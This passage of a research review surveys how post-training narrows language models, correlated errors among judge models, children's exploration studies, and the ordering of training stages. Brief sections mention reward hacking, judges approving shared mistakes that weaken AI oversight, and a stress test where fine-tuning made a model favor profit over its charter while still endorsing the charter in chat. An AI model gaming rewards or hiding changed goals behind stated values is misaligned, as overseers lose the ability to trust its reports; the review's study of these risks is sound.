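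Suppose raters split 60/40 between two views and the target is also 60/40. At β = 0.1, ordinary RLHF would express the majority view 98% of the time. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers this to 90%, and setting it to 0.9 lowers it to 68%. If the developer weakens the KL penalty by moving β toward zero, the majority's share approaches 69% with λ fixed at 1, but 100% under ordinary RLHF.

Among answers that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay the same as under RLHF, so the model still favors the best-rated ones. Soft preference learning instead spreads probability across all answers and doesn't let the developer choose the mix of views.

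The practical version is called stance-distribution matching (SDM). One judge model decides which prompts involve the chosen value, and another rates each answer on a seven-point scale from one side to the other. Training then compares the recent ratings with the target. Because SDM pools ratings from many prompts, a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider this reasonable, since users would still meet both perspectives across questions. But everyone who asked the same question could get the same view.

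Dierking and colleagues tested SDM in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding one side of one value while setting a target for another. In the first run, the model's default probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and its divergence from the target on the other value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second run improved proportionally less, partly because the two values overlapped, so the reward pushed against the target. In these two runs, SDM could control one default while training changed another. They leave open whether it also preserves steerability.

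### Similar answers from different models

Switching models may not help a user who finds one too narrow, because the second may give much the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each. The average embedding similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in a description of iPhone cases.

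As a baseline for these scores, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two relevant answers to the same prompt would easily exceed this. They reanalyzed the original answers and found that even pairs expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for calling answers convergent. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so there is some real convergence, but less than the raw scores suggest.

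The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, which seemed to produce two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. The two-cluster description was wrong, but it is still concerning that 90% of answers shared one idea. In a newer set of 15 models, a river appeared in 80% of answers.

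People might favor the river too, since it is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of other creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett (2025), which found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

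Better prompts may help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, which greatly increased variety as measured by embeddings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance.

None of this shows that preference fine-tuning is the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's output. But they also collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that reward models and model judges, whose scores guide preference fine-tuning, matched people less well on answers that divided the raters. Training on such scores could favor one group's taste where several answers are equally good.

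### Models that share mistakes

Similarity between models also matters when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

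Random choice is a weak baseline here, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share errors, since they would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. But a judge model will approve a mistake it shares with another model, whatever the reason. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

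In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same bias toward similar models across nine judges, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%. Song describes a proposal by Wataoka and colleagues (2024) to use judges from a different model family. This should reduce the bias but won't remove it if the families make similar mistakes.

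Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, a difference between two systems looked statistically significant only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges on a small set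 of trusted examples, which would reveal some of the mistakes the judges share.

Post-training may contribute to this problem. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that this trend is stronger among instruction-tuned models. They didn't compare training stages, so the result could come from SFT on similar data or from preference fine-tuning. They also found that a stronger model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes. Variety across models therefore seems useful for both training and oversight, even if each model is narrow.

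### A narrow default that changes on request

The argument for narrowing is that it suppresses answers a model should almost never give, but much of the argument against it is that it also suppresses views a user may reasonably want. A model could address both concerns by having a predictable default, adopting other reasonable views when asked, and refusing harmful requests however the user phrases them.

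Parts of this are clearly attainable. Recognition training and DPO with a strong KL penalty both left models with a one-sided default and high steerability. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a similar combination for ideas and creative writing. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B to give different answers when the system prompt assigned it different numbered roles. An answer earned a reward for differing from those given in other roles only if it was good enough. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Without a role number, it gives a single standard answer. Its average accuracy on general tests rose by about 10 points.

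It's less clear that a model can have all of these properties at once. Steerability means following instructions to change one's answers, which a safe model must sometimes refuse to do. Dierking and colleagues chose questions with two reasonable sides, so their results don't show whether recognition training would also make a model easier to talk into giving harmful answers. A developer who uses recognition training should repeat the safety tests afterwards. Where people disagree about whether a view is reasonable or harmful, someone still has to decide which instructions the model will follow, whatever the training method.

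Steerability also doesn't help people who don't know that there is another view to ask for, such as a collectivist answer instead of an individualist one. They see only the default, so on contested questions the default may need to be broader, which is the purpose of SDM. Steerability doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes either, because nobody can ask a judge model to avoid an error that they haven't noticed.

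## What studies of children show about early exploration

The idea that a learner can narrow its exploration too early comes largely from research on childhood. Young children often try options and consider explanations that adults dismiss, and in some experiments they learn more as a result. Far fewer studies have tested whether children who explore more widely become more capable later.

### Why childhood might be for exploring

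In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) starts from how much it takes to raise a human child. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, while children in foraging societies can't support themselves until they are at least 15. At rest, a four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the body's calories, compared with around 20% for an adult's. Parents, grandmothers and other carers have to provide for children for years.

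Gopnik proposes that childhood is useful because it provides a protected period of wide search. Because adults provide food and safety, children can try things that don't work, then use what they learned once they grow up. Honeybees split this work between scouts and workers, but a human who explores as a child benefits from it as an adult. Gopnik also argues that the abilities that help people explore conflict with those that help them carry out plans. Focused attention and self-control help adults do the latter, but they also filter out information irrelevant to the current goal.

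If this is right, species that depend on learning should take longer to grow up, and they generally do. Chickens hatch with narrow, well-developed skills and mature quickly. Among cabbage white butterflies, individuals that rely more on learning develop more slowly and have fewer young.

Gopnik acknowledges other explanations for this pattern. A large brain may take longer to grow, or children may need the time mainly to learn adult skills such as hunting. The value of a long exploratory period also depends on the environment, since an animal in a stable, predictable world may do better if it is born with the right skills.

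### Simulated annealing and local optima

The usual advice to explore early and narrow later makes sense because beginners have more to discover and more time to benefit from what they find. Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method named after heating a metal and letting it cool slowly.

Suppose a machine has six settings in a row, with scores of 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 9. A learner starts at the first setting and can move one step at a time. If the learner accepts only improvements, they get stuck at the second setting, a local optimum. To reach the best setting, which scores 9, they must first accept drops from 5 to 4 and from 4 to 2.

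Simulated annealing always accepts improvements and sometimes accepts losses. It accepts a drop of size $d$ with probability

$$P = e^{-d/T}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The table gives the chance of accepting both drops on the way out of each peak, assuming that the learner considers those moves.

| | Temperature 4 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the local optimum (5 → 4 → 2) | 47% | 0.2% |
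| Leaving the best setting (9 → 6 → 2) | 17% | less than 0.0001% |

A learner who always explores narrowly will probably stay at a local optimum, while one who always explores widely will keep wandering away from the best setting. Starting with wide exploration and narrowing it slowly gives the learner a good chance of finding the best setting and staying there. Narrowing too fast can still leave the learner at a local optimum, and if there is only one optimum, the early exploration is wasted.

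The same method could also describe an adult who approaches a new problem with an open mind and gradually settles on an answer. The analogy is specific to childhood only if children search more widely than adults do on the same problem.

### Learning unusual causal rules

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) tested whether children and adults could learn that a machine lit up only when two of certain objects, called blickets, were on it at once. In most people's experience, one cause is enough to produce an effect.

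The second experiment involved 74 children, mostly four or five years old, and 82 university students. Some participants first saw examples in which single objects worked the machine, others saw examples in which only a pair did, and a third group saw no examples. Everyone then saw the same ambiguous demonstration with new objects. Object D failed to light up the machine three times on its own, but the machine lit up whenever D and F were on it together. If one blicket is enough to work the machine, F is probably the only blicket, but if it takes two, D is probably a blicket as well.

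After seeing that it took two objects to turn the machine on, 92% of the children called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the adults. When asked which objects would turn the machine on, 21 of 25 children chose more than one, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. None of the children who had seen single objects work chose more than one, so a fondness for combinations doesn't explain the result. According to Gopnik, researchers found the same difference between children and adults in low-income groups in Peru, and low-income American children also did well.

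*When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) gives two main explanations for why children are more open to unusual ideas. Children may be more open because they know less, or young minds may be more exploratory by nature. Only the second would make childhood special, since an adult who knew equally little about a subject might be just as open. The experiment can't show which is right. The researchers also chose what everyone saw, so the experiment tested how people interpret evidence rather than how they look for it.

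Lucas and colleagues point out that adults would have the advantage in familiar situations, where their expectations are usually right. Openness also doesn't decline steadily with age. In a later study that Gopnik describes, teenagers were less likely than younger children to accept an unusual explanation of how a machine works, but more likely than school-age children or adults to accept an unusual explanation of someone's behavior.

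### Paying to find out

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022), participants saw 16 blocks, one at a time, each with black or white stripes or spots, and chose whether to put each one on a machine. A good block earned them one star or sticker, and a bad block lost them two. If they skipped a block, they lost nothing but did not see whether it was good. In one version, only blocks with white stripes were bad.

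This setup can create what psychologists call a learning trap. Someone who loses two stars on a white striped block may conclude that all white blocks are bad, or all striped ones. They then avoid good blocks that they would have had to try to discover the mistake. Of the 42 adults in the first study, 10% learned the true rule and 69% settled on a rule based on color or pattern alone.

Liquin and Gopnik compared 64 children with 45 adults and also asked participants to guess whether each of the first four blocks was good before seeing the result.

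| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blocks tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Average final number of stickers or stars | 8.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

The guesses did not clearly differ by age. The younger children expected many of the same blocks to be bad but tried them anyway. Their odds of learning the true rule instead of a simpler, wrong one were about ten times the adults' odds, and the odds for six- and seven-year-olds were about three times the adults'. However, neither group of children was clearly better than the adults at applying the rule to blocks of a new color.

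Liquin and Gopnik then tested whether the additional evidence caused the better learning. They randomly assigned 64 four- and five-year-olds and 70 adults to see either all four kinds of block on the machine, as an exploratory child would, or only three, as a typical adult would. Of those who saw all four kinds, 59% of the children and 43% of the adults learned the true rule, compared with 16% and 6% of those who saw three. Seeing all four kinds therefore improved learning at both ages, and children and adults did not differ significantly when they had the same evidence.

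Exploration improved what the children knew, but they explored too much to benefit from it within the game. After the test, the researchers told everyone in the four-kind group the true rule and let them play four more blocks. The adults gained an average of 2.6 stars. The children gained only 1.7 stickers because they kept trying blocks they had just learned were bad. Following one of the wrong, simpler rules perfectly would have gained them 2.

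### More than a decline in randomness

Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, studied a much wider age range, analyzing 281 people between 5 and 55 who searched for rewards on an 8 × 8 grid of tiles. Each person had 25 choices per round and could pick a new tile or return to an old one. Nearby tiles had similar rewards, so one good tile suggested where to find others.

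Younger children tried a larger number of different tiles, but they earned less on average and found lower maximum rewards. Among children aged five to eight, average rewards fell toward the end of a round. The children mostly moved to adjacent tiles, and the share of longer jumps didn't change reliably with age. Older participants adjusted their search more to what they had found, staying close after a high reward and moving further away after a low one. The extra exploration in early childhood was therefore inefficient, at least for this task.

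To find out what changes with age, Giron and colleagues fitted a model of each person's choices. The model estimates the reward $m$ of every tile and the uncertainty $u$ of that estimate, and then gives tile $x$ the value

$$V(x) = m(x) + \beta\,u(x)$$

The probability of choosing a tile is proportional to $e^{V(x)/\tau}$. The model describes each person with three parameters: how far they generalize from a tile to its neighbors, which affects both estimates; β, the bonus they give to uncertain tiles (unrelated to the β in a KL penalty); and τ, a temperature that controls how random their choices are. Explaining people's behavior required all three. All three changed quickly in childhood and little in adulthood, so a fall in randomness alone would not have accounted for the results.

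Giron and colleagues therefore apply the cooling analogy to how people learn as well as to what they choose. Children's learning strategies change a lot at first, then less as they approach adulthood. The researchers compared this path with those of several optimization algorithms, including simulated annealing. The best-performing algorithm also followed the human path most closely, and none found a strategy reliably better than the one adults already used. But each participant took part at only one age, so the study doesn't show how any individual changed. It also doesn't show that exploring as children made the adults better at the task.

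Other experiments separate novelty and uncertainty as reasons for exploring. In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) had 122 people aged 8 to 27 look for coins hidden by a series of creatures. Each creature had its own favorite hiding places, so a familiar place could still have an unknown payoff. When two places had nearly equal expected rewards, children, adolescents and adults all chose the more novel one about 59% of the time. Children chose the more uncertain place 53% of the time, adolescents 49% and adults 42%. The adults in this study explored less because they were more averse to uncertainty, though they liked novelty as much as the younger participants did.

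Some exploration by younger people is careless. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, Dubois, Bowler and colleagues (2022) tested 97 people between about 9 and 17 and found that younger ones more often chose at random, ignoring what they knew about the options. But even preschoolers explore selectively. In *What's in the Box?* (Lapidow and Bonawitz, 2023), children aged four and five chose between an open box of marbles and a closed one with unknown contents. Their choices depended on how much they knew about the likely contents, how many marbles they could expect, and whether looking inside would help them later.

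### Tasks in which older children explore more

In some kinds of play, children explore more broadly as they get older. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Pelz and Kidd in which children aged 2 to 12 played a tablet game about feeding monsters. Older children's play was more varied, while younger children tended to repeat the same actions.

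Colantonio and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five studies of 432 children aged 3 to 11. The children opened envelopes of small toys, clicked on science facts or played with digital toys that had hidden functions. For each action, the researchers recorded whether the child stayed with the same item, switched to another or stopped playing. Older children switched more and stayed less, but age explained only about 3% of the variation in either. The pattern came almost entirely from the studies with digital toys. Children's behavior showed no clear change with age in the envelope and science-fact studies, but those studies were smaller and didn't include the youngest children.

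With the digital toys, older children also remembered more of the functions afterward. Better memory may be one reason they moved on sooner, since a younger child may need to press a button several times to remember what it does. But switching is an imperfect measure of breadth, because a child can switch constantly between two buttons without trying any others.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which children explore more than adults. In Liquin and Gopnik's game, trying a block could mean losing two stickers, and on Giron and colleagues' grid, each new tile used up a choice that could have gone to a tile known to be good, so adults had a reason to stop exploring. Exploring a toy carries no such penalty, so memory, attention and skill, which improve with age, are more likely to be the limits. Gopnik allows for this, noting that younger children are better at imagining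 new uses for a familiar object but worse at making a useful new tool, which requires both new ideas and the ability to select one and carry it out.

Whether children explore more than older people therefore depends on the task and on what researchers count as exploration. The evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that young children are more willing to give up rewards for information and to accept an unusual explanation.

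### From early breadth to later competence

To learn whether early exploration has lasting benefits, researchers have to follow the same children for years, or change how widely young learners explore and then test those learners later. Comparing age groups on one task can't show whether the benefits last.

Bornstein, Hahn and Suwalsky (2013) report in *Physically developed and exploratory young infants* that babies who explored more actively and had more mature motor skills at 5 months did better academically at 14 years. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the mother's education, verbal intelligence and caregiving, the home environment and the child's behavior. But they combined exploration with motor maturity, so exploration may not explain the link.

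Muentener, Herrig and Schulz (2018), in *The Efficiency of Infants' Exploratory Play Is Related to Longer-Term Cognitive Development*, tested 130 infants up to four times over nine months. They measured attention to new toys, generalization from one toy to another, interest in faces, imitation, and efficiency of exploration, which was how many parts of a toy the infant touched relative to the time spent playing. Efficiency was the only measure that stayed fairly stable from one visit to the next, and the only one related to IQ at age three.

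The correlation between efficiency and IQ was 0.37 in only 36 children, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.62. Their average IQ was 120, well above the usual 100. Even if the link is real, it concerns how much infants explored in a given time, not how long they explored or whether they preferred new things.

A Dutch study found that babies who were more curious at 8 months tended to have higher IQs at three and a half, but only among the most curious third (Hedrih, 2025, *Infants who display greater curiosity tend to develop higher cognitive abilities*).

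All these results are correlational. An infant who learns quickly may explore efficiently and later do well on an IQ test, even if the exploration didn't contribute to the score. Temperament could also influence both exploration and later scores, and *Understanding Object Exploration* examines how closely temperament is related to the way infants handle objects.

Training experiments are more informative about cause. *Active Motor Training Has Long-term Effects on Infants' Object Exploration* compared infants who practiced handling toys while wearing special mittens to infants who had passive training. The active group later explored objects more with both hands, and the difference grew over time. The training had not taught the actions that the researchers measured, so early experience seems to have led to further exploration. But the study didn't test whether the infants became better at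 anything besides exploration.

Gopnik lists many species in which the young explore more than adults, from hyenas facing a puzzle box to young rats that approach a signal for an electric shock, but these are again comparisons between ages. Animal experiments can test the effects of early play more directly because researchers can deprive young animals of it. In *Brief Periods of Socialization and Later Behavior in the Rat*, published in 1978, Einon, Morgan and Kibbler raised young rats alone except for an hour a day with a partner. Rats with a playful partner later behaved much like rats raised in groups, while those whose partner was too drugged to play behaved more like isolated rats. This is causal evidence that early play affects later behavior. However, play fighting gives a rat social contact and exercise as well as varied experience, so the benefit may not come from breadth.

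The closest parallel among human experts is the contrast between athletes who try several sports and those who specialize early. Güllich, Macnamara and Hambrick combined data on 6,096 athletes in *What Makes a Champion?*, a 2022 meta-analysis. Compared with athletes who reached only national level, world-class adults had started their main sport later, practiced it less and practiced other sports more when young. They had also progressed more slowly at first. Among young athletes the pattern was reversed, and the best performers had specialized earlier.

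This fits the idea that narrowing early improves performance now but limits it later. The evidence is correlational, though, because nobody assigned the athletes to their sports. Exceptionally talented children may reach the top even if they start late, and early specialists may drop out because of injury or boredom. Coached practice in other sports predicted adult success, but informal games that young people organized themselves had almost no association with it.

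For *Variety Wins* (2018), Ossmy and colleagues trained simulated soccer-playing robots to walk, which gave them complete control over the training. They trained one team on the winding, stop-and-start paths they had recorded infants taking during free play, and other teams on straight lines, circles or squares. The infant-trained team consistently beat the others over 1,000 simulated matches. Among teams trained on different groups of infant paths, the team with the most varied paths did best.

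In this experiment, varied practice caused better performance on a different task. But a soccer match requires constant turning, stopping and starting, so the infants' paths may also have resembled the test more closely than a circle or a straight line does. The experiment changed how much variety the robots met but not when they met it, so it supports varied training but doesn't show that the variety has to come first.

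Timing is central to Gopnik's argument, but none of these studies isolates its effect. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups of learners the same total amount of varied and focused practice, with the varied practice first for one group and last for the other, and then test both groups on new tasks. Without such a comparison, the benefits of early breadth can't be separated from the benefits of breadth at any age.

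## Ordering training stages to keep breadth

Researchers can give identical neural networks the same training in different orders, which they can't do with children. Some of these experiments support the advice to narrow late. Others suggest that too much early exploration does harm, or that the amount of training matters more than its order.

### How far the comparison with childhood holds

Text prediction gives a base model its breadth, but the model learns by imitating text that people have already written and never tries something to see what happens. This makes it imperfect to compare text prediction to childhood and preference fine-tuning to adulthood. The children in Liquin and Gopnik's game chose which blocks to test, and seeing more of the results helped them learn the rule. In *AI Papers*, Gopnik lists a 2023 article with Yiu and Kosoy that contrasts imitation with innovation and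 discusses what children can do that language models can't yet.

If exploring means trying things and learning from the results, a language model starts to explore only in reinforcement learning, when it samples its own answers and training rewards some of them. DPO on a fixed set of pairs involves no exploration. The usual training sequence therefore doesn't follow the order of childhood, in which exploration comes before narrowing. In the Olmo 3 Think line, for example, SFT removed most of the base model's diversity before reinforcement learning began.

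Another difference is that a developer can keep the base model, whereas an adult can't go back to being four. If a tuned model turns out to lack something, the developer can train a fresh copy of its base differently. Retraining takes time and money, but the narrowing isn't permanent. A customer who has only the finished model will find it harder to undo.

The order of training stages also matters more for learning than for the variety users see. Narrowing a model before a stage in which it learns from varied answers may limit what it can find in that stage. Moving preference fine-tuning to the end avoids this, but users see only the finished model, so if preference fine-tuning removes half of the remaining variety, they still get a narrow model.

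### Critical periods and loss of plasticity

Early training could also do harm by making later learning harder, as seems to happen with language in childhood. The 2025 paper *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* gives two explanations for these critical periods. Either the brain loses plasticity (the ability to learn new things) on a biological schedule, or learning one language itself reduces the ability to learn another. The paper recommends testing these explanations with computational models, which have no biological schedule.

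In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, as happens to a child adopted abroad. Traces of the first language persisted, mostly in the earliest layers. The models later relearned that language 14% faster than models never trained on it. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had not been trained on the first language. Early learning can therefore have lasting effects without a biological clock, and a skill that seems lost may be partly recoverable.

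Other experiments found that long training on one thing can block learning of another. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) measured how many steps a language model needed to learn a new skill after training on other data. It needed about 500 steps without the other training and about 1,100 after 600 or 1,200 steps of it. After 3,600 steps of other training, the model failed to learn the skill in 4,400 further steps. The paper attributes this to the network running out of uncommitted attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Resetting some attention heads restored the model's ability to learn.

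*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained small models, including ones with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, on a series of languages and then tested how well they learned Vietnamese. After training on enough languages, the models learned Vietnamese less well.

These experiments make loss of plasticity plausible, but they don't show that preference fine-tuning causes it. They also don't separate the effects of narrow training from those of long training. If long training is the problem, a broad but very long early stage could also reduce plasticity.

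### Shorter, broader SFT

The most direct way to protect later learning is to use varied SFT examples, stop before the model memorizes them, and leave preference fine-tuning until late. *EvoLM* (2025) trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same 100,000 SFT examples for 1 to 32 passes, then gave each copy the same reinforcement learning. Performance on unfamiliar tasks peaked at two to four passes and then declined. Reinforcement learning also improved the heavily trained copies less.

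A smaller gain doesn't by itself show damage, because a model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) gives better evidence of damage. Models with too much SFT made overconfident predictions. During reinforcement learning, they had larger gradients (the values used to update the weights) than moderately trained models, but their weights changed less and their rewards improved less.

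The SFT checkpoint with the best test score may be a poor starting point for the next stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating a small set of examples many times could raise scores after SFT but reduce the gains from later reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that early SFT checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning, although a model that will get no further training may need several passes over the data.

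Heavy SFT is sometimes harmless, and too little can be worse. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started reinforcement learning from four SFT checkpoints. The model learned poorly from the earliest. Results were much better from the checkpoint at 2,000 SFT steps and no worse from the one at 4,000, when the model had nearly memorized its examples. Thorough practice may have been more useful here than it would be for general chat, because SFT was teaching skills that the model would need to combine later.

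Developers could also skip SFT, but the RL-Zero models show that this is risky. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, concludes that SFT followed by reinforcement learning usually gives the best reported results. Going straight to reinforcement learning can preserve more exploration, but it can also lead to collapse or reward hacking.

A different loss function can preserve variety without shortening SFT. Suppose a model gives four possible next words probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the training example contains the third. The standard loss takes probability from all the other words, and with enough repetition it pushes the third toward 100%. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called GEM. In its simplest form, GEM takes probability only from the model's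 current top choice and stops once the example's word is the most likely. In this example, GEM would leave the first three words nearly tied at about 30% each.

With Llama 3.1 8B, GEM improved results from repeated sampling by 5 points in chat and 8 points in programming. It often needed only half as many samples to match standard SFT, and it reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 83%. Li and colleagues argue that the extra variety should also help preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they measured these gains on the SFT model itself.

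None of these experiments compares early with late preference fine-tuning. The case for putting it last rests on how heavy SFT affects reinforcement learning and on evidence that DPO also narrows a model. Training two copies of a model on the same data, one with DPO before RLVR and one with DPO after it, would test this directly.

### Preference signals during pretraining

The opposite approach is to teach preferences from the beginning, so the model never has to unlearn bad behavior. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this with models of 124 million parameters. Their most successful method, conditional training, puts a marker before each sentence or line of code to label it good or bad. Classifiers and rules judged the text in place of people. The model learns from both kinds, and the developer then prompts for good text by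 starting each answer with the good marker.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. In a test on leaking personal information, the score was 0.0013 when the labels were present throughout training, 0.0018 when they covered the last half and 0.0023 when they covered the last tenth. Starting early worked best, but it also gave the model more labeled text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

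Conditional training somewhat reduced the range of words in the samples, but Korbak and colleagues found no collapse. The models were about as accurate on language tasks as ordinarily pretrained ones, though they did worse on a set of Python exercises. Conditional training is attractive for preserving breadth because the model still learns from the text it should not imitate. Filtering out that text reduced general ability more on two of the three tasks.

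Later work suggests that the start of pretraining isn't always the best time to introduce safety material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added safety material at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or not at all. The material included rewritten harmful text, examples of refusals, and tags marking dangerous content. All the models were otherwise trained only on safe text.

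With ordinary sampling, the models that started getting the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and those that never got it were the least safe. With a search method that uses the tags to avoid harmful continuations, starting at the beginning worked best. Average scores on general tests varied only from 35.6% to 37.2%. The amount of safety material also differed between the models, but more of it didn't consistently make them safer, so timing probably had some effect of its own.

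In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. The base model chose a harmful action in 9% of test scenarios, down from 45% without the documents. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on the documents chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. General ability fell by at most 4 points.

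But a small amount of conflicting data can reverse the effect of this kind of early training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained the base model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%. Both versions still endorsed the charter in chat, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the change.

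Tice and colleagues' result may have lasted because their later training didn't contradict the early documents. Early preference signals are therefore safest as a supplement to later training that is consistent with them. They might preserve breadth if they let developers use less preference fine-tuning, but none of these studies tested that directly.

### Reinforcement learning that explores first

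A developer can also vary exploration within reinforcement learning by starting with a high temperature or a reward for high entropy and reducing either over time. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested constant entropy rewards in RLVR. The largest could make the model collapse, and the smaller ones did worse than their proposed method.

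Their method changes what earns the reward. In ordinary RLVR, each correct answer earns a reward of its own. In pass@k training, the software considers groups of $k$ answers and rewards a whole group if at least one answer in it is correct. If $W$ of $N$ sampled answers are wrong, the average group reward is

$$\bar R = 1 - \binom{W}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and the strength with which training makes each correct answer more likely is

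$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar R}{\bar R}}$$

Setting $k$ to 1 gives ordinary RLVR. The table shows $A$ for a problem with eight sampled answers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Ordinary RLVR | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0 |

When six answers to a problem are correct, every group of four contains at least one of them, so Pass@4 training stops changing the model on that problem. Ordinary RLVR keeps concentrating probability on the answers that already work. Once the model has found more solutions, a stage of ordinary RLVR can make it more reliable.

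Chen, Qin and colleagues tried this order on two Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved on the first try and within $k$ tries.

| Training | 7B, first try | 7B, $k$ tries | 32B, first try | 32B, $k$ tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary RLVR | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

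Exploring first helped the 7B model greatly and the 32B model slightly. Much of the difference came from code-breaking puzzles. The 7B model solved 1% of them after ordinary RLVR and 97% after both stages, while the 32B model reached 96% with ordinary RLVR alone. Early exploration may help most when a model would otherwise miss a method that works.

The two-stage models also had an extra round of training, and the table includes no run in the reverse order, so the order may not account for all of the gain. Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, and they still benefited from an exploratory stage despite any variety they had lost by then.

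This experiment does not show that the method would work with preference scores. A group reward depends on a program that can identify the one correct answer. With a reward model, the best score in a group might belong to an answer that exploits one of the reward model's mistakes, and a larger group would be more likely to contain such an answer.

### Too much early exploration

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied exploration within a single answer, where a model tries an approach, checks it and tries another. They trained a small Llama model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training began with easy games of three numbers and moved to harder games of six. One copy of the model had a limit of about 1,000 tokens throughout, while another had a limit of 256 on the easy games and 1,000 on the hard ones.

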